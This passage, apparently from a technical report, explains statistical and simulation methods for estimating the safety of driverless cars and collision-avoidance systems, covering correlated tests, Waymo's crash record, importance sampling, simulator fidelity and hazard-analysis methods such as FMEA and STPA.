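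The classical and Bayesian calculations above both assume independent trials. That is reasonable for a reactor protection system that acts rarely and returns to the same state after each demand, but doubtful for a car, which may make several mistakes in a row because it has driven into fog. A fault can also corrupt the software's internal state, so that one failure makes the next more likely.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent such clusters with two numbers. One is x, the overall failure probability, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is then

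(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals x, this becomes the earlier formula. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would get through 3,000 independent trials without a failure only 5 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.9, failures arrive in runs averaging ten, and the same system gets through 3,000 trials without a failure 74 per cent of the time. It would take about ten times as many trials to bring that back down to 5 per cent.

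Since λ is usually unknown, the researchers let the assessor express some doubt about independence and then find the worst prior that fits. In a nuclear protection example, they found that assuming independence could make the conclusions extremely optimistic.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the analysis to driverless cars and to tests in which some failures occur. They report that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more failure-free testing can eventually reduce that confidence. A very long run without failures begins to suggest less that the system is reliable and more that the tests stayed in easy conditions and the failures will come together later. Assuming that test results are independent is not always optimistic, though, and they also identify conditions in which the assumption makes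 little difference.

### A new version or a new city

The 3/p rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. A fleet covering 4 million miles a week would take more than 15 months to drive 275 million miles, and its developers would probably change the software many times in that time.

Zhao and colleagues apply the same conservative method to a car that has covered 69 million miles without a death, and whose makers then release a new version or take it to a second city. The assessor has some confidence that the death rate will be no higher than before. The further miles needed to restore 95 per cent confidence depend on how strong that confidence is:

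| Confidence that the change does no harm | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1 per cent therefore requires further driving equal to more than a quarter of the original test. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident that the changed car is no worse, the car needs more driving after the change than it did before. This is because the original figure of 69 million miles relied on a strong belief that the car met a very ambitious goal, while the assessor believes only that the changed car is probably no worse. If engineers repeat the verification behind the original belief, they may be able to justify the 90 per cent confidence again and start from there.

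A longer record with the old version helps only up to a point. After a very large number of failure-free miles, the worst prior that fits the assessor's belief is one in which the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse. Further evidence about the old version then gives this possibility more weight, so the new version needs more miles.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

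In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad calculated how far logs that do not separate false alarms from misses can mislead a cautious assessor. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that a monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions, wants 95 per cent confidence in a looser bound, and always uses the worst prior consistent with that 90 per cent confidence.

The missing detail has no effect until the monitor first fails. In one case, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion. If the second assessor also cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

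The assessor with less information therefore reached the more confident conclusion, although both had assumed the worst. An assessor who knows that the failure was a missed danger has to consider that a good monitor might almost never miss one, in which case the failure is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed cannot draw that inference. When a log doesn't record whether failures were misses or false alarms, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest. Their figures are illustrative and are not accident rates for a whole vehicle.

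### Waymo's record against these thresholds

The largest published record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rates on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked.

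| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The reduction in injury crashes is far larger than chance could explain. The percentages imply about 183 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. For serious injuries and deaths, the figure is about 3, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The count of 3 could be low by chance, but its 95 per cent interval extends to about 9, which would still be a reduction of 85 per cent. The distances in the RAND study were much longer because it considered improvements of only 5 or 20 per cent.

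The total is just short of 275 million miles, and even at that distance the 3/p rule would support a claim about deaths only if there had been none. Waymo reports no separate death rate and says it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference.

The comparison with human drivers is open to several objections:

- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo must report even minor contact, whereas people often don't call the police. The benchmark for injuries therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. This is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Removing the correction altogether would reduce the difference from 82 to about 74 per cent, so the conclusion does not depend on it.
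- **Different roads and times.** San Francisco's benchmark for injuries is more than three times that of Phoenix. Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive, but it cannot adjust them for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.
- **Drunk drivers and old cars.** The benchmark includes both. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for recent models. There is no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If the same share applied to serious injuries, excluding them all would cut the expected 58 crashes to about 34, still far more than 3.
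- **Empty cars.** A Waymo travelling between customers has nobody inside to hurt. The company answers that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that airbags, which open whether or not anyone is in the car, show a similar reduction.

The serious-injury figure relies on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it cannot get one in time. If five such cases later proved serious, the count would rise from 3 to 8 and the reduction would fall to about 86 per cent. Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases data that let others repeat the calculations.

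The benefit also varies by type of crash. Collisions with other vehicles at junctions injured someone in 15 cases, against an expected 404. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, which injured someone in 88 cases, against an expected 169.

The record combines many software versions, so it describes the service over several years rather than the next release. Waymo acknowledges this and says it uses a separate approval process and safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough. The totals also exclude freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from those roads in 2026 as an "imminent hazard", after incidents that included three taxis entering a closed construction zone. Waymo said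 its encounters with freeway roadworks had caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of injuries and collisions would have missed them even if it had included freeways.

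## Finding failures and estimating rare ones in simulation

Nobody gets hurt when a simulated car crashes, and a thousand simulators can drive far more miles than a test fleet. But naive Monte Carlo, which runs scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile, is slow when failures are rare. If the failure probability is p, the estimate after N runs has a relative standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1/√(Np). Reducing this error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. At one minute per run, a thousand simulators would need about ten weeks, and would have to start again after each change to the software.

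### Steering the simulation towards a failure

Engineers can search directly for failures to repair. They choose a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and the worker at the roadworks. An optimisation algorithm then varies the scenario and keeps the changes that shrink the gap. Engineers call this falsification, because a single failure disproves the claim that the system is always safe. Failures may still exist even if the search finds none.

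Falsification often produces crashes that nobody could have prevented. If a worker steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car has to brake at 20 m/s² to stop in time, about twice what tyres can manage on a dry road. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore such limits and so reject driving systems unfairly.

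Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a learning agent that controls the random events in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each step t it chooses a disturbance x_t. A model of the real environment gives the probability density of that disturbance in the current state s_t. Among all sequences that end in failure, the agent looks for the one with the largest product

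p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

It learns by trial and error from three kinds of reward:

- After each step it receives log p(x_t | s_t). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences earn more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.

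Suppose one route to a crash needs two events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and another needs a single event with a probability of 1 in a million. The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −9.2 for the first route and −13.8 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. With a large enough bonus, it learns to cause a failure before it looks for more likely ones.

### Near misses between simulated aircraft

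Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system on airliners. (The neural networks in the Reluplex study were for ACAS Xu, the related system for unmanned aircraft.) *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator combined complicated models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the agent chose seeds for the random number generators instead of controlling every detail. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulator to the same state, even though the collision-avoidance software's internal state was hidden.

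The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

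In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot then followed the advice to climb, which took the aircraft back towards the other one. The three-aircraft searches exposed a weakness in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. All three then got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The researchers considered other failures extremely unlikely in practice because they required such violent manoeuvres.

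The team also searched for encounters in which only one system failed. From 2,700 starting situations they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed, and from another 2,700 they found 39 on which only TCAS did. All these results depend on the simulation model, which had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by pilots who ignored the advice.

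### Why the number of failures gives no rate

The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters, but this is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the search had 2,000 attempts at making each encounter go wrong. A better search algorithm would have found more failures without any change to the aircraft. Lee and colleagues also quote a test of a later version on about six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.017 per cent, about a thousandth of the rate in the search.

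Like a coverage figure, a count of failures does not account for how likely each scenario is. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios. This can be done without traffic data, but it does not give a crash rate.

A car that passes the hardest scenarios may still fail easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for consistency between harder and easier scenarios and for a related property, and most fell short.

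### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets engineers steer the simulation and still estimate the failure probability. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes it as common in studies of scenario-based testing. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q(x) that contains more dangerous situations than the operational profile p(x), then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the difference:

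estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

As before, f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the tests include a situation 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a worker steps into the open lane in one roadworks scenario in 10,000, and the car hits the worker in 1 per cent of those cases. The failure probability is one in a million. The tester makes the worker step out in half the runs:

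| | Share of real scenarios | Share of test runs | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker steps out | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Worker stays put | 0.9999 | 0.5 | About 2 |

In 20,000 runs, the worker steps out about 10,000 times and the car hits the worker about 100 times. Each collision has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated probability of a collision is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would have needed 100 million runs to achieve the same precision.

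### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting divides the route to a failure into stages without changing the probabilities of individual events. For example, the gap to the vehicle in front might fall below 10 metres in 1 run in 100. Of those runs, 1 in 100 might reach a gap below 2 metres, and 1 in 100 of those might end in a collision. The probability of a collision is the product of the three probabilities, or one in a million.

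Whenever a run reaches the next stage, the tester saves the state of the simulation and later starts many new runs from it with fresh random numbers. About 30,000 runs per stage, or 90,000 in all, would give a relative standard error of about 10 per cent if the errors at each stage were independent. The real error is usually larger, because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other.

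Splitting works badly when a failure gives no warning. If the detection software suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian in plain view, the earlier gaps are little help in predicting which runs will end in a crash. The tester must also be able to restore the state of both the driving software and the simulated road.

### How much faster the methods are

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to a complete driving system on a simulated 2-km stretch of motorway. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded traffic drove the five other cars. They estimated how often the time to collision fell below a threshold. To find a good sampling distribution q(x), the researchers ran a batch of scenarios, shifted the distribution towards the most dangerous 1 per cent, and repeated. Under the final distribution,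 the other cars tended to box the test car in, and those behind it were 20 per cent faster.

It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain random simulation with the same number of runs. The paper also reports a speed-up over real driving of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, but much of that comes from running simulations in parallel and faster than real time.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains. The simulated vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability learned by a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task because so few moments in traffic affect whether a crash happens. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful moments, more than 99 per cent of the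 training data, and trained on the rest.

They compared the number of tests with what plain simulation of natural traffic would need for the same precision, a relative standard error of about 18 per cent:

| Test | Plain simulation | Feng and colleagues' method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
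| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on a physical track among virtual vehicles. Nobody could drive a real car round a track 25 million times, so the plain-simulation figures in those rows must have been calculated.

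On the 400-metre motorway, the car crashed in 0.3 per cent of the steered runs, about 20,000 times its crash rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Checking this took 234 million runs in natural traffic, which is possible for a short motorway scene but not for most complete driving systems. The researchers varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but left conditions such as weather for later work.

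Some of the same researchers have since tested a full driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The tests also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed.

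A separate test covered 14 basic skills, and the system passed six. It hit pedestrians who walked into the road outside a pedestrian crossing in 79 per cent of cases. The team left out cases where a car cut in and avoiding it would need harder braking than any the team had observed in human drivers. This avoids the kind of unfair test that Li and colleagues criticise.

Testing a system this unreliable does not show whether the method works for rare failures. Plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. It would need about 33 million miles to produce as many with a car as safe as a human driver, and developers need importance sampling when failures are that rare.

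### How a small error can hide a missed failure

Suppose the car in the roadworks example has a second fault: low sun makes it drive into the cones in one of every 100,000 scenarios where the worker stays put. This raises the true failure probability to 11 in a million. The tester runs the same 20,000 scenarios, and the worker stays put in about 10,000 of them, so there is a 90 per cent chance that the second fault never appears. If it doesn't, the estimate remains one in a million with a reported error of 10 per cent, although the true figure is 11 times as high.

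In most of the other cases, the fault appears once. That single failure has a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to about 101 in a million, nine times too high. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the correct value over many repetitions of the whole test, but a team usually runs the test only once.

The reported error is calculated from the spread of the failures the tester saw, so it doesn't account for a kind of failure that never appeared. The rule of three divided by p gives a sounder limit. The 10,000 runs in which the worker stayed put and nothing went wrong support only the claim that failures in that case are rarer than about 1 in 3,300, a limit 300 times the estimate.

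Feng and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their network in a more usual way, on data collected with its current policy. The number of crashes rose during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting tests underestimated the true crash rate. Collecting the data with a fixed policy solved the problem in their experiments.

O'Kelly and colleagues' study may contain a milder case. For one driving system at one threshold, 1.3 million plain runs gave a probability of 0.00133, while 100,000 steered runs gave 0.00108, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. For a second system, which used a camera, the steered estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. Chance could explain some of this, and for the first system the steered estimate was higher at the strictest threshold. But steered runs would also give underestimates if they missed some kinds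 of failure.

Testers can reduce the danger by starting several searches from different kinds of scenario and by making a large share of the runs ordinary random ones. They also have to keep q(x) above zero wherever a failure could occur, because weighting cannot correct for scenarios that the tests never include.

### When to trust a simulator

These methods estimate the failure probability in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. Engineers therefore compare simulated manoeuvres with the same manoeuvres on a track, and simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic.

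To check simulated sensor data, testers can rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator and compare what the detection software reports for the recording and the simulation. This matters more than whether the simulated image looks real to a person, because a convincing image may still lack the glare that makes the software miss an orange jacket. For traffic, they compare simulated and recorded speeds, accelerations, lane changes and hard braking. Earlier researchers had made such comparisons for the imitation method that O'Kelly and colleagues used.

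Liu and colleagues also compared crash rates, finding 2.93 crashes per million miles for their simulated human drivers and 3.00 in Michigan's records. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), the team had adjusted how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the crash frequencies fitted real crash data. The close match therefore mainly confirms that the adjustment worked. A stronger test would be to predict the crash rate of a city whose data was not used in the adjustment. The team had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

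Regulators want manufacturers to justify their simulators. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* presents the regulatory text with explanations and examples, and includes frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulations. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless cars already has such a framework. It covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the car's operational design domain (ODD). An assessor can use these criteria to reject a poor simulator, but they do not measure how far its errors could shift a failure estimate.

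### Risk Estimation Fidelity

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* proposes a measure for that purpose. Let θ̂_r be the failure probability estimated from real scenarios and θ̂_s the one estimated from simulated scenarios. A simulator has (ε, α) Risk Estimation Fidelity if

P(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

In the paper's example, ε is 2 percentage points, α is 5 per cent, and a "failure" is a near miss. The figures are invented:

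1. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The probability that the estimates agree within 2 points comes out at 83 per cent, so the simulator fails.
2. The team doubles the number of simulated scenarios and finds 102 near misses in 4,000. The probability rises to 91 per cent, which is still too low.
3. The team improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. The probability is now just over 95 per cent, and the simulator passes.
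4. In 50,000 further simulated scenarios there are 1,415 near misses, or 2.83 per cent. Sampling error gives a range of 2.7 to 3.0 per cent. Adding 2 points on each side for the simulator's possible error widens it to between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence.

The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of 2.1 to 4.7 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, so in this example the simulation added nothing. A smaller ε would help but requires more road data. Certifying agreement within half a percentage point would take about 5,000 road scenarios, even if the simulator matched the road perfectly.

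This is a serious limit for safety claims because, if the failure probability is one in a million, 5,000 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures to compare. The paper says that its calculation does not cover such rare events and suggests a Bayesian version as future work. A team can use the measure for near misses now, but would still need a reason to believe that a simulator with an accurate rate of near misses also has an accurate rate of deaths. Even when the simulated and real failure rates match, the failures themselves may differ.

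### Scenarios written by machines

People can write only a limited number of scenarios by hand, and search algorithms mostly vary the parameters they are given. Language models can generate scenarios by combining a description of the system with general knowledge about the world. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a generator that runs on a laptop. One language model reads the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, then writes a scenario in a structured format. A second model criticises the scenario, and the first uses the criticism to improve it. A simulator then runs the scenario, and depending on the result, the program either asks for similar scenarios or tries something new.

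Hodge and colleagues report that this produced more edge cases and exposed more hazards in simulation than the techniques they compared it with. They also review programs that turn crash reports and road diagrams into scenarios, or that use a system's past failures to find similar situations in a database. Such tools are useful for finding faults because an engineer can examine each failure and discard the absurd ones.

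The realism of generated scenarios is harder to establish. The second model in Hodge and colleagues' generator may reject a scenario that breaks the stated criteria, but two language models can make the same mistake about how a road crew behaves. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that individual drivers' behaviour and the overall distribution of scenes must both be realistic. Checking either requires recordings of real traffic.

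A learned world model is a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts how a scene will develop and in some cases also generates the camera images. The imitation drivers in O'Kelly and colleagues' study are a limited form of such a model. Unlike a replayed recording, they react when the test car does something new. The search could shift the average of each adjustable network parameter by at most 0.01, a limit meant to keep their driving reasonably human. But small changes to a network do not guarantee realistic driving, and recordings contain few of the dangerous moments in which realism matters most.

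Importance sampling needs two probabilities for each failure: the scenario's probability in real traffic, p(x), and its probability under the sampling distribution, q(x). A language model that writes scenarios normally provides neither probability, so a team can't calculate a failure rate from those scenarios alone, even if a thousand of them produce failures. To include one in a risk estimate, the team has to work out from traffic data how often such a situation occurs. The recordings may contain no examples of a rare situation, such as a foreman beckoning beside a flooded lane.

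## Whether the list of possible situations was complete

Tests and risk estimates leave out any situation that nobody has listed, and no complete list exists to check against. Engineers use systematic methods to imagine what could go wrong, watch for new situations in service, and estimate how much they have not yet seen.

### Four methods of listing what could go wrong

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences. Many teams also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and use the scores to decide what to fix first.

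Fault tree analysis starts from the harmful event and works back to its causes, which analysts join with AND and OR. For example, a car might enter a closed lane only if its map lacks the closure AND its cameras miss the cones. If these failures are independent and have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the probability of the event is 1 in 100,000. A tree can show combinations that FMEA tends to leave out, because FMEA usually considers one failure at a time.

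HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each intended flow or action and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late", "as well as" and "other than". If a car is meant to follow the cones to the left, "less" could mean that it moves only halfway across, and "as well as" could mean that it follows the cones while also dodging something on the road.

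System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Then they work out why a controller might take such an action.

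All four methods depend on what the participants can think of, though a language model can suggest more. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, asked one for conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, then used a shortened list to choose 200 camera frames out of 1,000. The detector missed a pedestrian in a listed condition in 98.5 per cent of the chosen frames, against 34 per cent of randomly chosen frames. But 634 of the 1,000 frames had none of the listed conditions, so a random choice would score only about 37 per cent even if the detector failed in all the remaining frames. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the list was complete.

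### One hazard, two methods

Suppose the hazard is that a driverless car enters a closed lane at roadworks. Part of an FMEA might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Effect at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | The car sees the cones late or not at all |
| Data link | The closure notice never arrives | The planned route still uses the closed lane |
| Brakes | They respond slowly | The car passes the first cone before it slows |

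STPA looks at the car's commands. For the command "change lane", its four standard questions might produce these answers:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The car does not give it | The car stays in its lane as the cones close it off |
| The car gives it in the wrong circumstances | The car moves between two cones to avoid a slow lorry |
| The car gives it too early or too late | The car moves back before the last cone |
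| The car stops too soon or continues too long | The car halts halfway between the lanes |

The FMEA doesn't cover the car that slips between two cones, because no component has failed. An analyst could add "the planner chooses the wrong lane" as a software failure, but the method doesn't help the analyst find out when that would happen. STPA prompts the analyst to look for the circumstances and then the reasons, such as software that ranks the lorry above the cones. It can also cover the people who put out the cones and the staff who decide which motorways the cars may use.

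STPA handles the dirty lens less well. It would probably list the dirt as one of many reasons for missing information, without the part-by-part detail that a maintenance engineer needs. STPA can also miss whole groups of hazards if the control diagram is incomplete. If the diagram leaves out a police officer who can override the lane markings, none of the four questions will be about one. Hindsight also helped with the second table, since Waymo's cars did drive between cones in May 2026.

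### When two teams analyse the same system

If these methods were close to exhaustive, two competent teams would produce nearly the same list. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009), two hospital groups separately carried out this analysis on the use of the same two antibiotics, and only 17 per cent of the failures appeared on both lists.

In *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods* (2014), Potts and colleagues compared two methods of identifying risks at a clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. A healthcare version of FMEA identified 72 risks, and a structured "what if" discussion identified 61. Each method found fewer than half of the other's risks. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

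The overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both lists missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second. Here the overlap was at most 30, so the estimate is at least 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146 risks. With an overlap of 30, the two lists together would contain 103, leaving more than 40 that neither found. This assumes that every risk is equally easy to find and that the two exercises were independent. The estimate is too low when obvious risks turn up on both lists, and too high when the two methods cover different areas.

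The evidence on which method is best is mixed. In a 2012 MIT thesis on a blood-gas analyser, Vincent Balgos counted about 175 causes of hazards from STPA and about 75 from an earlier FMEA. But a longer list may divide the same causes more finely. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to one car's collision-avoidance system and judged the results similar. The low overlap between teams supports using several methods and several teams more strongly than any of these counts supports relying on STPA alone.

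### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers test the scenarios in area 2 directly. When a test shows that the car mishandles one, they change the software or restrict where the car may drive, and the scenario moves to area 1. They have to search for the scenarios in area 3, using long drives in varied traffic, randomised simulation, and analysis of incidents. Each scenario they find moves into area 2. The makers then have to argue that the risk left in areas 2 and 3 is acceptably low.

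The scheme describes the task well but does not measure it, because nobody can count the scenarios in area 3. A fall in new discoveries may only mean that the drivers kept to the same roads. A software update that improves one manoeuvre may also make another worse, so a situation that engineers tested last year can become dangerous again without anyone knowing.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

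Statisticians can estimate how often new types of situation will appear even if they know nothing about those types. The Good-Turing rule, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next observation is of a new type at

N₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team records 10,000 trips and sorts each by its most unusual situation. If 37 types appear only once, the chance that the next trip brings a new one is 37/10,000, or 0.37 per cent.

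This works because a trip picked at random from the 10,000 can be treated as if it were the next one. It would have brought a new type only if no other trip was of the same type, which is true of 37 trips. If the team stopped updating its list after the 10,000 trips, about 370 of the next 100,000 would involve something not on it.

The estimate depends on how the team defines a type. Suppose 60 of the trips involved a closed lane, and the team counted them all as one type. If it now separates them by layout, lighting and the presence of police, and 45 of them become unique, the estimate rises from 0.37 to 0.82 per cent. The estimate reaches 100 per cent if the definitions are so fine that every trip is unique, and falls to zero if they are as coarse as "roadworks" and "no roadworks". Two companies with identical cars could therefore report very different figures, just as they could with catalogue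 coverage.

The rule also assumes that the next trip comes from the same environment as the earlier ones, and that the trips are independent. An estimate based on ten thousand trips on city streets does not apply to the first week on a motorway. If three taxis drive into the same road closure on one night, a type of situation that would have been counted once is counted three times and drops out of N₁, so the estimate falls even though the team has learnt nothing more.

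Someone also has to notice that a situation is new. A car that fails to recognise a line of cones may log the trip as ordinary, and the failure that the team needs to find then makes the estimate too low. People can catch some of these cases by reviewing recordings, police reports and complaints.

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule for when to stop collecting data. It compares the task to completing a set of stickers when some are rarer than others. The testing team adds an imaginary undiscovered scenario type to its list, gives it a probability, and simulates how many samples it would take to see every type at least once. If the team has already collected more samples than that without finding a new type, under the rule it treats the list as complete.

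In one fictional example, a team had 50,000 samples of motorway driving, covering 45 types of scenario. If a missing type made up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, about 30,000 samples would be enough to see every type with 95 per cent probability, so the list passes. If it made up 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 333,000 samples, so the list fails. These figures are close to three divided by the missing type's frequency, the rule for failure-free tests. "Complete" therefore means only that no type above a chosen frequency is likely to be missing. The method also requires varied data and a correct label for every sample. A list that includes "lane closure" passes even if it omits the kind of closure that the car handles badly.

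### Koopman's argument about rare surprises

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that developers who hope to make a car safe by driving it and fixing each problem that appears may never make it safe enough. Their success depends on whether surprises come from a few common kinds or a great many rare ones.

Imagine two regions in which a car meets a dangerous surprise every 10,000 km on average. One region has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100,000 km. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion km. The developers drive a million kilometres in each region and fix every kind they meet.

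| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds fixed | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Reduction in later surprises | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |

The developers did the same amount of work in both regions, but in the second the car is hardly any safer. They could use a Good-Turing count to find out which region they were in, because in the second nearly every kind of situation has appeared only once.

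The example assumes that each fix covers only one kind of situation, which is too pessimistic. Teaching a car to stop for any solid object deals with fallen ladders, sofas and kangaroos together. Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events helps, but he also wants cars to recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and to respond safely. If cars stopped every time they met something new, many stops would be unnecessary and some would be dangerous. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Waymo as saying it makes over half a million trips a week. At the invented rate of 0.37 per cent, a fleet of that size would meet something new on about 1,850 trips a week.

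### What Waymo's cars missed in 2025 and 2026

The events behind Waymo's recalls show how gaps arise in practice. A gap may be a situation that was never on the list, a listed situation without the variant that mattered, or a known problem that the company did not fix adequately. Waymo does not publish its list, so anyone sorting the events into these types has to rely on what the cars did and how Waymo explained it.

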